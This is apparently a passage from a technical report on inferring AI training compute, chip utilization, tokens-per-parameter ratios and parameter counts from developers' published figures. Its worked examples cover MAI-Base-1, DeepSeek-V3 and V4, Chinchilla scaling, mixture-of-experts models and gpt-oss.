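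12 × 10,240 × (13 × 8,192 + 65 × 512) = 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

This adds 8% to the count and raises the utilization from 18.5% to 20.0%. Microsoft's figure is rounded, so the exact match is partly luck, but attention explains both the direction and the size of the difference.

Microsoft's technical report also explains why the layer dimensions seemed to imply too many parameters. Only every other layer has experts, and the block leading out of each expert is half the size of the block leading in. The model's width is 6,656, not 6,652. Adding up all the blocks this way gives the published figures of 962 billion total parameters and 34.7 billion active ones.

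The next table shows how far the percentage moves for this one run.

| Operations counted | Hours | Peak speed | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 459 | 16-bit | 18.5% |
| Parameters and attention | 459 | 16-bit | 20.0% |
| Parameters and attention | 510 | 16-bit | 18.0% |
| Parameters and attention | 459 | 8-bit | 10.0% |
| Parameters only | 510 | 8-bit | 8.3% |
| Parameters, attention and a full repeat of the forward pass | 459 | 16-bit | 26.6% |

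The last row is an upper limit because Microsoft recomputed some intermediate results and moved others to the host computers' memory. Both 26.6% and 8.3% can describe the same run, so someone who compared 26.6% from one developer with 8.3% from another might wrongly conclude that the first had engineers three times as good.

Counting spare chips can also distort the estimate. A GB200 rack holds 72 chips, but Microsoft used 64 per rack and kept the rest as spares. At that rate, 8,192 working chips occupy 128 racks, which hold 9,216 chips in total. Anyone who calculated utilization from the installed chips, or from the power supply built for them, would underestimate it by a ninth.

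Publishing utilization instead of the overhead hours would have revealed the same run length. With attention included, pre-training took 6.76 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20% utilization and 90% goodput, 8,192 chips would take 509 hours to do this. Without the goodput figure, an outsider who assumed 80 to 95% would still have estimated 483 to 573 hours.

Microsoft's batch size lets us calculate the time per parameter update. Each update used 134 million tokens, which is 8,192 passages of 16,384 tokens, or one passage per chip. Training on 30 trillion tokens therefore took about 224,000 updates, at 7.4 seconds each. The 6.5 hours of repeated work correspond to roughly 3,200 updates, so the chips processed about 425 billion tokens beyond the 30 trillion.

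Attention accounts for a larger share of the compute in the two mid-training stages, which used longer passages. If each token attends to all earlier tokens in its passage in the 13 global layers, attention adds 27% to the operations at 65,536 tokens and roughly doubles them at 262,144. Including attention raises the base model's compute from 7.0 to 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same utilization and goodput as pre-training, the two stages would have taken about 68 and 10 hours, bringing the base model's total training time to about three and a half weeks.

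### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on 2,048 H800s. Dividing the hours by the number of chips gives 54 days. Pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the factor-of-six rule, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This is 35% of an H800's 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak.

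DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8-bit arithmetic. The 35% figure is better to compare with Microsoft's 18.5%, since both use the 16-bit peak and the same count of operations. The 17% figure is more useful for estimating how much faster the run might have gone. The 35% and 17% figures both leave out attention and DeepSeek's "multi-token prediction", in which the model learns to predict more than the next token. *DeepSeek R1*, a page of technical notes on DeepSeek's models, says this method requires more computation per training step. The chips were therefore somewhat busier than either percentage suggests.

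DeepSeek may not have measured the 2.664 million chip-hours directly. It reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and 14.8 × 180,000 is exactly 2,664,000. The total looks like a processing rate multiplied by the number of tokens, in which case it may leave out interruptions. At 90% goodput, the run would have occupied the cluster for about 2.96 million chip-hours, or 60 days. That would only just fit DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months, so goodput could not have been much lower.

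DeepSeek's utilization was nearly twice Microsoft's, but each of Microsoft's GB200 chips did about a third more useful arithmetic per second because its 16-bit peak speed is two and a half times that of DeepSeek's H800s. An outsider estimating the length of a run should therefore take utilization and peak speed from the same kind of chip.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's cost

DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours for all training stages by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million. It said this total excluded earlier research and experiments. The blog post *DeepSeek v3* compared the hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many, and concluded that a developer could now train a leading model for less than $6 million.

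Most of that gap comes from the number of operations. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is also 11 times DeepSeek's total, so the two companies got similar work out of each chip-hour, and DeepSeek's claim does not require unusually efficient use of its chips.

Analysts used the utilization check to answer people who thought DeepSeek had understated its hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* used the published parameters and tokens, a 55-day run and a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit format. These inputs give a utilization of about 23%. Epoch AI judged the reported hours "if anything high" for such a model. At the 30 to 50% utilization that Epoch AI considers usual, the run would have needed 1.2 to 2.0 million chip-hours.

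The difference between 17% and 23% comes from which version of the chip one assumes. Epoch AI assumed H800s on plug-in cards, which are slower than the version that manufacturers build into servers with NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. DeepSeek describes writing software to make full use of NVLink, which suggests, but does not prove, that it used the faster version. The hours are plausible under either assumption.

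The check cannot prove that the reported hours are true, because it sets no firm upper limit on them. It rules out only claims below about 460,000 hours, which would have been physically impossible on the faster chips. A false claim of 2.664 million hours would pass if DeepSeek's engineers had actually achieved lower utilization and needed more time. The check also relies on DeepSeek's token count, which nobody outside the company can verify, although anyone can download the model and check its parameters.

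Still, errors of this kind could not turn $5 million into hundreds of millions. At 15% of the 16-bit peak, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu use, DeepSeek's pre-training would have taken 6.2 million chip-hours and cost $12.3 million at the same rental price. Doubling the token count as well would raise the cost to about $25 million.

The much larger estimates cover more than the final training run. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* called the $6 million headline wrong, comparing it to quoting one item from a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. It put DeepSeek's hardware spending well above $500 million over the company's history and noted that a single innovation in V3's attention took a team several months to develop. This is a fair objection to the headline, but it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figure for the final run. Even renting the same 2,048 chips for a whole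 year would have cost $36 million at DeepSeek's price, more than six times its published total.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* cautioned readers to consider how compute numbers served DeepSeek's story about itself. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports another narrow figure that the company gave later. It covered training the reasoning model R1 on 512 H800s, but not the much larger cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. Dividing a cost total by the developer's stated hourly price gives the number of chip-hours. At $2 an hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on all 512 chips.

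### What DeepSeek published about V4

DeepSeek's report on its next major version, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), still gives the figures needed to calculate the number of training operations. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the introduction, where the V3 report had its cost table, gives no chip-hours or cost. The descriptions of the training software and pre-training omit these too, along with the number of chips and the utilization.

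Outsiders can only estimate V4's chip-hours from V3's figures. If DeepSeek got as much work from each chip-hour as it did with V3, training V4-Pro took 7.9 million H800-hours and training V4-Flash took 2.0 million. These estimates are less reliable than the compute totals because DeepSeek changed the architecture and training software and may have used different chips. V4-Flash activates so few parameters that its utilization may have been lower than V3's.

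The V4 report includes some timing percentages. One change to the connections between layers added 6.7% to the duration of a pipeline stage, a part of the training step. A method for preventing sudden jumps in the prediction error added about 20% to the running time while it was active. DeepSeek omitted the underlying times, so neither percentage gives the speed of the run. The report also gives a maximum batch size for V4-Pro of 94.4 million tokens, so the run made at least 350,000 updates. With the average time per update, readers could estimate the length of the run, even without the number or type of chips.

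DeepSeek left out these totals but explained much of the engineering, including how it overlapped communication with computation, divided the optimizer's work among chips, and decided which intermediate results to recompute. A competitor with its own cluster would probably find these explanations more useful than a utilization percentage.

### What a competitor learns from utilization

Utilization tells a competitor how well a training system performed but very little about how its engineers achieved that performance. Microsoft's account of MAI-Base-1 shows the difference because it includes both. The team developed the model through several versions, and the first one on GB200 chips started at 18% utilization and ended at 22%. From those two numbers alone, a competitor would know that the engineers had made training about 1.2 times faster. Microsoft lists four of the changes:

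| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Better overlap of communication between chips with computation | 1.10× |
| A custom attention routine to replace a slow one | 1.06× |
| Dividing the optimizer's data differently, which freed memory and avoided some recomputation | 1.03× |
| A rewritten routine for preparing tokens to go to the experts | 1.03× |

Multiplying the four gives 1.24, which accounts for the whole rise from 18% to 22%. No calculation from published totals could have separated them.

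A better model can also have lower utilization. In a later version, Microsoft increased the experts from 192 to 512 and gave each one smaller matrices to multiply. Utilization dropped from 22% to about 16%, and further engineering raised it only to 20%. Microsoft kept the new design because it learned more per operation. In another test, Microsoft compared its alternating layers with a design that had experts, including a shared one, in every layer. The alternative learned slightly more per operation but ran about a fifth slower, so Microsoft rejected it. A competitor who saw only the chosen design's utilization would not know which alternatives Microsoft had rejected or why.

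Microsoft also accepted lower utilization to make its runs exactly repeatable. It turned off a feature that lets network switches add up numbers from different chips, because the order of addition can slightly change the result. The reported 20% therefore partly reflects this choice, and a competitor who did not need exact repeatability might get higher utilization from the same hardware.

The percentage has some practical value. A company that reaches 10% with a similar model on the same chips learns that twice the speed is possible, and it can use the 20% figure to plan how many chips to rent and for how long. But utilization changes slowly and is easy to guess roughly. In a study of the growth in training compute, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models, and utilization among them rose by a factor of about 1.1 per year. Training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 per year,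 mostly because developers used more chips, faster chips and longer runs.

Microsoft's written explanations would save a competitor more time, though they are far from working software. For the final version, the team found that dividing the parameters among chips to save memory caused too much communication. It moved intermediate results to the host computers' memory instead, which let it return to the faster arrangement. An experienced engineer could act on that advice. The rewritten routine for preparing tokens is harder to copy. Microsoft says the rewrite raised the share of available memory bandwidth used from 10% to about 80%, but a competitor would still have to write the code.

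## Reading the tokens-per-parameter ratio

The tokens-per-parameter ratio describes how a developer divided its training compute between a larger model and a longer training run. It can also suggest how much extra training the developer did to get a smaller model that costs less to run.

An outsider can calculate the tokens-per-parameter ratio, D/N, from any two of training compute C, active parameters N and training tokens D. Because C is about 6ND, the ratio is about C/(6N²) when the token count is missing and 6D²/C when the parameter count is missing. Squaring N or D roughly doubles the effect of an error in it, so if compute is known and the parameter count is 10% too high, the ratio comes out 17% too low.

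### The compute-optimal split

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text cannot be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs.

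With compute fixed, a developer that adds 1% to the parameters must remove about 1% of the tokens. The parameter penalty then falls by α percent of itself, and the data penalty rises by β percent of itself. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/6N and solving for N gives the compute-optimal split:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

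If α and β are equal, the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute, so the best tokens-per-parameter ratio is the same for every compute budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants they published for this formula imply about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding the published constants had made the fit worse. Working from data points recovered from a chart in the paper, they obtained

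L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, these constants give an optimum of 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. A budget a thousand times larger lowers the ratio only to 15, a change well within the uncertainty of the fit.

The result also holds despite some uncertainty about the parameter counts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15% from those calculated by applying the standard formula to the listed layer dimensions. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. Adding a constant to every count, as happens when one researcher includes lookup tables and another leaves them out, affected the result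 more because it made the best ratio change with the budget.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

Before 2022, most developers of large models used far fewer tokens per parameter than this. In an influential 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. Under their recommendation, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and used 300 billion tokens, a ratio of 1.7. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and used the same number of tokens, a ratio of 1.1. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, had a ratio of 0.5.

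Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to how Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Training works best when the learning rate falls over the planned length of the run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run and read off results partway through, which made short runs on less data look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Most of the team's models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

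To test their prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher's compute budget to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as many tokens. This model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also needed less compute to run. The comparison was not fully controlled, since Chinchilla used a better optimizer and a slightly different data mixture, but the formula also predicts a large advantage. With Besiroglu's constants, a compute-optimal run would have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

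At that time, a developer that knew the right ratio and kept it private would have had an advantage worth roughly half a training budget. Publishing just the parameter count and the token count would have lost most of that advantage. A competitor who learned that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, had beaten Gopher could have copied the ratio without running any of the 400 experiments.

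In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated that better algorithms made training 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, relative to the LSTM, an older type of neural network. This correction, the change from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's, accounted for a factor of 3.7. That is about 16% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is needed to compare shares because the factors multiply. The change from LSTMs to transformers, the design nearly all language models now use, accounted for 72%.

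Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7 from the loss formula, using the rounded constants that Besiroglu's team had criticised. With the refitted constants and the same budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the factor is about 2.4, or 11% of the total. The 3,360 is also uncertain, because Gundlach's team extrapolated it from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Even in the more stable of their two tests, changing the measured difference between LSTMs and transformers by a quarter moved the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860.

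Gundlach and colleagues also warn that nobody knows which rule many developers followed. For example, Kaplan's rule, as they write it, would have given Gopher about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion training tokens for the same compute budget. Gopher was already much closer to the optimum, so DeepMind had less to gain from the correction.

### What a wrong ratio costs now

The optimum of about 20 for dense models is now public, and small departures from it are cheap. Suppose a developer makes a model k times the optimal size without changing the compute, so that it has to divide the tokens by k. The part of the loss above E is then multiplied by

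(βk^(−α) + αk^β) ÷ (α + β)

For a model twice the optimal size, this is 1.031. In compute-optimal runs, the same part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.178), so the 3.1% increase is equivalent to a compute factor of 1.031^(1/0.178), or 1.19. The oversized model therefore took 19% more compute than an optimal run with the same loss. The table repeats this calculation for other sizes, assuming an optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The last column compares each model with the compute-optimal model that reaches the same loss.

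| Size relative to the optimum for the same compute | Tokens per parameter | Compute needed, relative to an optimal run with the same loss | Size, relative to the optimal model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.25 | 1.94× | 5.6× |
| 2× | 5 | 1.19× | 2.2× |
| 1× | 20 | 1× | 1× |
| ½ | 80 | 1.18× | 0.55× |
| ¼ | 320 | 1.92× | 0.35× |
| ⅛ | 1,280 | 4.1× | 0.26× |

Training at double or half the optimal ratio takes only about 4% more compute to reach the same loss. A competitor that already knows the public optimum would therefore save little compute by learning another developer's exact ratio.

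The lower half of the table shows why developers over-train. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing the loss on a fixed training budget, which excludes the compute needed to run the model. At 80 tokens per parameter, training takes 18% more compute than at 20, but the model is 45% smaller. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model has saved as much compute as the extra training used once it has processed about 1.2 times the number of tokens in the optimal training run. At 320 tokens per parameter, that multiple rises to about 4.3.

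An outsider can also run this reasoning backwards. If a developer expects the finished model to process T tokens, training and use together take 6ND + 2NT operations. The cheapest way to reach a given loss satisfies

1 + T/3D = (αA/N^α) ÷ (βB/D^β)

Epoch AI's table *training tokens per parameter* lists Alibaba's dense model Qwen2-72B as trained on 7 trillion tokens, or 96 per parameter. The right side of the equation is then about 1.83, so T is about 17 trillion. Alibaba's choice makes sense if it expected the model to process about that many tokens.

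This is at best a rough indication of intent. Anyone can download Qwen2-72B, so other people pay for much of its use, and Alibaba may have chosen the size to suit common hardware. Running a model also uses chips less efficiently than training it does, so a small model has a larger advantage than a count of operations suggests. The constants come from training runs that used DeepMind's architecture and data and at most 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research showing that a lower ratio is best for higher-quality data.

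The formula may also be slightly wrong. It adds the penalties for size and data, whereas *Skaling* (2026) tests a version in which they interact. On one full set of training runs, the interacting version's error when predicting larger models was about a third of the original formula's, but the two errors were almost equal for the most distant predictions.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most large models released recently are mixtures of experts, and the dense formula does not apply directly to them. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) counts only the computation that each token activates. This corrects the compute figure, but the loss also depends on the inactive parameters.

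*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports an experiment that kept the computation per token constant and varied the number of available experts from 2 to 256. The loss fell steadily as experts were added, and the benefit was greater at larger compute budgets. Microsoft AI found the same pattern with 8 active experts per token. Its version with 256 experts would have needed about 35% more compute to match the one with 1,024. Two models can therefore have the same active parameters, tokens and tokens-per-parameter ratio but different losses.

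Studies disagree about the best share of active parameters, partly because they hold different things constant. *Towards Greater Leverage* fixes the computation per token and finds the lowest loss at 0.8%, the smallest active share tested. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) instead fixes the total size and puts the theoretical optimum at 40% for a model with 30 billion parameters and 22% for one with 671 billion. At a fixed total size, activating more parameters lowers the loss but requires more computation per token, so the paper also gives a lower optimum that accounts for efficiency. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, activates 5.5% of them.

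The best ratio may also depend on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that accuracy on reasoning tasks was highest near 20 tokens per total parameter and fell on either side, while memorization benefited from fewer tokens per parameter. The number of active experts also affected the results, so the ratio alone was not enough to predict reasoning ability.

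Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 is unusually helpful because it gives the intended ratios as well as the totals. The company ran most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, which it describes as near the compute-optimal region. It typically trains its main models at 500 to 1,000 so that they are more compact for heavy use. The ratio for MAI-Base-1 is 865, or 967 including mid-training.

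Measured against Microsoft's own test range, MAI-Base-1's tokens-per-parameter ratio is 4 to 9 times the optimum. If the loss rises around that optimum as it does for dense models, over-training increased the compute needed for the same loss by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5. Using the dense optimum of 20 instead would put the ratio at 43 times the optimum and the compute at 3.2 times what was necessary. The developer's stated intent therefore changes the estimate of the extra compute more than any refinement of the arithmetic could.

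### Ratios of recent models

The next table compares MAI-Base-1 with open-weight models, using the totals their developers published. It counts pre-training tokens where developers report them separately.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
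| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 | 38 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 34.7 billion | 962 billion | 30 trillion | 865 | 31 |
| Qwen 3 32B (dense) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,130 | 1,130 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1,310 | 43 |
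| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 22 billion | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 1,640 | 153 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 40 trillion | 2,350 | 367 |

DeepSeek's ratio rose from 400 for V3 to about 670 for V4-Pro, and the smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, has a ratio of about 2,500. This fits a wider trend, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown by a factor of 3.1 per year since 2022. At that rate, a ratio of 20 becomes about 600 in three years.

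Part of the increase probably comes from the move to mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3 looks heavily over-trained if only active parameters are counted, but its ratio of tokens to total parameters is almost exactly Chinchilla's. Several of the largest models in the table have between 16 and 43 tokens per total parameter, which may reflect how much data developers had rather than a shared optimum. Token counts in the table differ by less than a factor of three, whereas active parameters differ by a factor of 31, so most of the variation in tokens per active parameter comes from model size.

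The Qwen 3 family is the clearest example, because Alibaba says it trained all the models on 36 trillion tokens. The ratio is 1,130 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 60,000 for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Alibaba may have chosen one dataset and used it for every size, in which case the individual ratios are weak evidence of how it expected people to use each model.

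For the same reason, an outsider cannot estimate a missing token count from a typical ratio. Qwen 3 30B-A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, has a ratio of 12,000. Applying ratios from 400 to 12,000 to gpt-oss-120b gives between 2 and 62 trillion tokens. That range is much wider than the one calculated from chip-hours for any plausible range of utilization.

### What the ratio cannot distinguish

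Token totals count repeats, so the ratio doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text. MAI-Base-1's dataset held 29.2 trillion distinct tokens, and training used 30 trillion, an average of 1.03 passes. Microsoft's breakdown by source shows a lot of repetition, even though the average is close to one pass.

| Source | Distinct tokens available | Tokens used in training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
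| Code | 7.4 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.53 |
| Web text | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.06 |

The model cannot have seen more distinct tokens from a source than the number available or the number used in training. Adding the smaller of these two figures from each row gives at most 16.9 trillion distinct tokens, or 487 per active parameter instead of 865. The true figure may be lower because each row combines several datasets, and Microsoft repeated some more than others. Its search for the best mixture allowed up to eight passes.

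Repetition also makes the loss formula less reliable, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that never finished one pass through their data. Published totals may not show whether a run repeated data. Epoch AI could not tell whether the last trillion of the 9 trillion tokens used to train Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B were new or came from a partial second pass.

The ratio also doesn't show whether people or models wrote the text. Microsoft's Phi-4, a dense model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 714 tokens per parameter. Its developers report that 40% of the mixture was synthetic text and another 15% was web text that a model had rewritten. GLM-5's ratio is almost the same, and MAI-Base-1's is only about a fifth higher, although MAI-Base-1 used no synthetic text in pre-training. An outsider with only these ratios would have no reason to suspect that Phi-4's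 data was so different.

Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, creates a similar gap. The student benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, but its parameter and token counts don't reflect that compute. Careful data selection can also outweigh a large difference in the ratio. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) claims that, on multilingual tests, the company's 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens (a ratio of about 330) outperformed a rival 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 28 trillion tokens (a ratio of about 23,000).

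The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Chinchilla's vocabulary had about 32,000 entries, while MAI-Base-1's has about 200,000. Tokens from a larger vocabulary usually contain more text, so 865 MAI-Base-1 tokens probably contain more text than 865 Chinchilla tokens.

The ratio usually leaves out reinforcement learning too. A developer can stop pre-training early and use the saved compute for reinforcement learning, and an outsider would see only a lower ratio. The omission can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run.

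A developer planning a lot of reinforcement learning also has a reason to choose a higher ratio, because a model with fewer active parameters needs less compute to generate each attempt. In the equation for T, those attempts count as use, even though they happen before release. The 17 trillion tokens calculated for Qwen2-72B would therefore include any text that Alibaba expected the model to generate during its training.

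## Adding an open-weight model from the same developer

Outsiders can learn more from an open-weight model than from published parameter and token counts, because they have every parameter and can measure the design exactly. If the same developer also sells a closed model, they can assume that it is a larger version of the same design.

### What the files contain

An open-weight release usually includes the parameters, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a short configuration file with the dimensions that software needs to rebuild the network. One of these dimensions is the width, the number of values that represent a token as it passes from layer to layer. OpenAI gives these figures for its two gpt-oss models:

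| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Width | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used for each token | 4 | 4 |
| Vocabulary entries | 201,088 | 201,088 |
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Bits per expert parameter | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| File size | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |

The parameter counts follow from the other dimensions through the N × M rule for blocks (inputs times outputs), which Epoch AI also applies to vocabulary tables. For gpt-oss-120b, the calculation has three parts:

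1. The two vocabulary tables have 2 × 201,088 × 2,880 = 1.16 billion parameters.
2. Attention has 2,880 × (4,096 + 512 + 512 + 4,096) = 26.5 million per layer, or 0.96 billion in 36 layers. The 4,096 comes from 64 attention heads with 64 numbers each, and the 512 from 8 smaller sets that the heads share.
3. Each expert has three blocks of 2,880 × 2,880, or 24.9 million parameters. With 128 experts in each of 36 layers, that makes 114.7 billion.

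The sum is 116.8 billion, which matches the published total. OpenAI's model card doesn't state the inner width of an expert, but dividing the published 114.71 billion expert parameters by the other factors gives 2,881, so the width is almost certainly 2,880.

The file size reveals the number format of the released files in a similar way. At 4.25 bits each, the expert parameters take up 60.9 billion bytes. The other 2.1 billion parameters take up 4.2 billion bytes if they are 16-bit numbers. The total is 60.7 GiB, almost exactly the published size.

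The files describe the model only as it was at the end of training. They don't include the training text, the number of tokens, the order of the stages, the batch size or the learning-rate schedule. OpenAI's card describes the data as text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and adds little else. Such omissions are normal. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, though Mozilla does mention a Swiss public consortium that released its data and training code. Even Microsoft AI, whose report describes its data processing in detail, withheld the full list of datasets and suppliers, partly for competitive reasons.

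The weights don't reveal failed experiments either. Someone with the weights of MAI-Base-1 could count its 512 experts but would not learn that Microsoft had also tried 256 and 1,024.

### Microsoft's scaling ladder

Developers usually test new ideas on small models, and the results are more likely to carry over if the large model has the same proportions. Microsoft AI calls its series of test models a scaling ladder. The number of layers determines every other dimension, starting with the width:

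width = layers × 256/3

In the ladder models, as in MAI-Base-1, every other layer has 512 experts. The ladder models compress each token to half the width before it reaches the experts. The next table shows part of the ladder and the model that Microsoft finally trained.

| Model | Layers | Width | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L12 | 12 | 1,024 | 0.365 billion | 3.9 billion |
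| L24 | 24 | 2,048 | 1.5 billion | 30 billion |
| L42 | 42 | 3,584 | 6.1 billion | 159 billion |
| L66 | 66 | 5,632 | 21.7 billion | 615 billion |
| L78 | 78 | 6,656 | 35.6 billion | 1,015 billion |
| MAI-Base-1 | 78 | 6,656 | 34.7 billion | 962 billion |

Suppose Microsoft had published this ladder without the last row, and an outsider learned only that MAI-Base-1 had a width of 6,656. Multiplying by 3/256 gives 78 layers, and the L78 row then gives 35.6 billion active and 1,015 billion total parameters. These are 2.6% and 5.5% higher than the real figures.

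The difference arises because DeepEP, the software library Microsoft used to move tokens between chips, requires the compressed token's size to be divisible by 512. Half of 6,656 is 3,328, which is 6.5 times 512, so Microsoft reduced the compressed size to 3,072 and made each expert slightly wider inside. No outsider could have predicted this from the ladder, but it hardly changes the result.

The outsider could identify the model from an estimate within about 250 of its true width. Every sixth layer can attend to all the earlier text in the passage, so the number of layers has to be a multiple of six, and the possible widths are therefore 512 apart (6,144, 6,656, 7,168 and so on).

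One small model would also be enough for someone who knew that width and depth grow together in this family. The parameter count therefore grows roughly with the cube of the number of layers. Going from 24 layers to 78 multiplies it by 3.25³, or 34.3, and 34.3 × 30 billion is 1,030 billion. Active parameters need more care because the vocabulary table grows only with the width. Multiplying all 1.5 billion by 34.3 gives 51 billion, which is far too high. Multiplying only the active parameters outside the vocabulary table, then adding the larger model's table, gives 39 billion.

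### Guessing without the ladder

Without the published ladder, an outsider would have to guess the rule, because a single released model shows the ratio of width to layers but not whether the developer keeps that ratio in larger models. The number of experts may also change. The next table applies several reasonable assumptions to a model with Microsoft's design and a width of 6,656.

| Assumption | Layers | Experts | Active parameters | Total parameters |
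|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth grows with width | 78 | 512 | 35.6 billion | 1,015 billion |
| Depth stays the same as in L24 | 24 | 512 | 11.9 billion | 313 billion |
| Depth grows, with 192 experts as in an earlier Microsoft design | 78 | 192 | 35.5 billion | 393 billion |
| Depth grows, with the largest number of experts Microsoft tested | 78 | 1,024 | 35.8 billion | 2,011 billion |

The total parameter counts differ by a factor of more than six, and the active counts by a factor of three. The number of experts hardly affects the active count, so an outsider who is confident about depth can estimate training compute fairly well without knowing the total size.

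Predicting a model's parameter count from its width alone can fail badly, as it does for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both have a width of 2,880 and experts of the same size, but the larger model has 1.5 times as many layers and four times as many experts per layer, so it has six times as many expert parameters. Someone who used this rule with only gpt-oss-20b as a reference would have predicted 20.9 billion total parameters for the larger model, but the real total is 5.6 times as large. The prediction for active parameters would have been closer, at 3.6 billion compared with the real 5.1 billion.

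Even a published rule needs checking. Microsoft says the number of attention heads equals the number of layers, rounded up to a multiple of 16, but five of the eight ladder models in its table don't follow this. The 36-layer model, for example, has 32 heads instead of 48. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 8 fits all eight. At 78 layers both rules give 80, so the mistake doesn't affect the example above, but it would affect estimates for some other sizes.

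### Recovering a closed model's width

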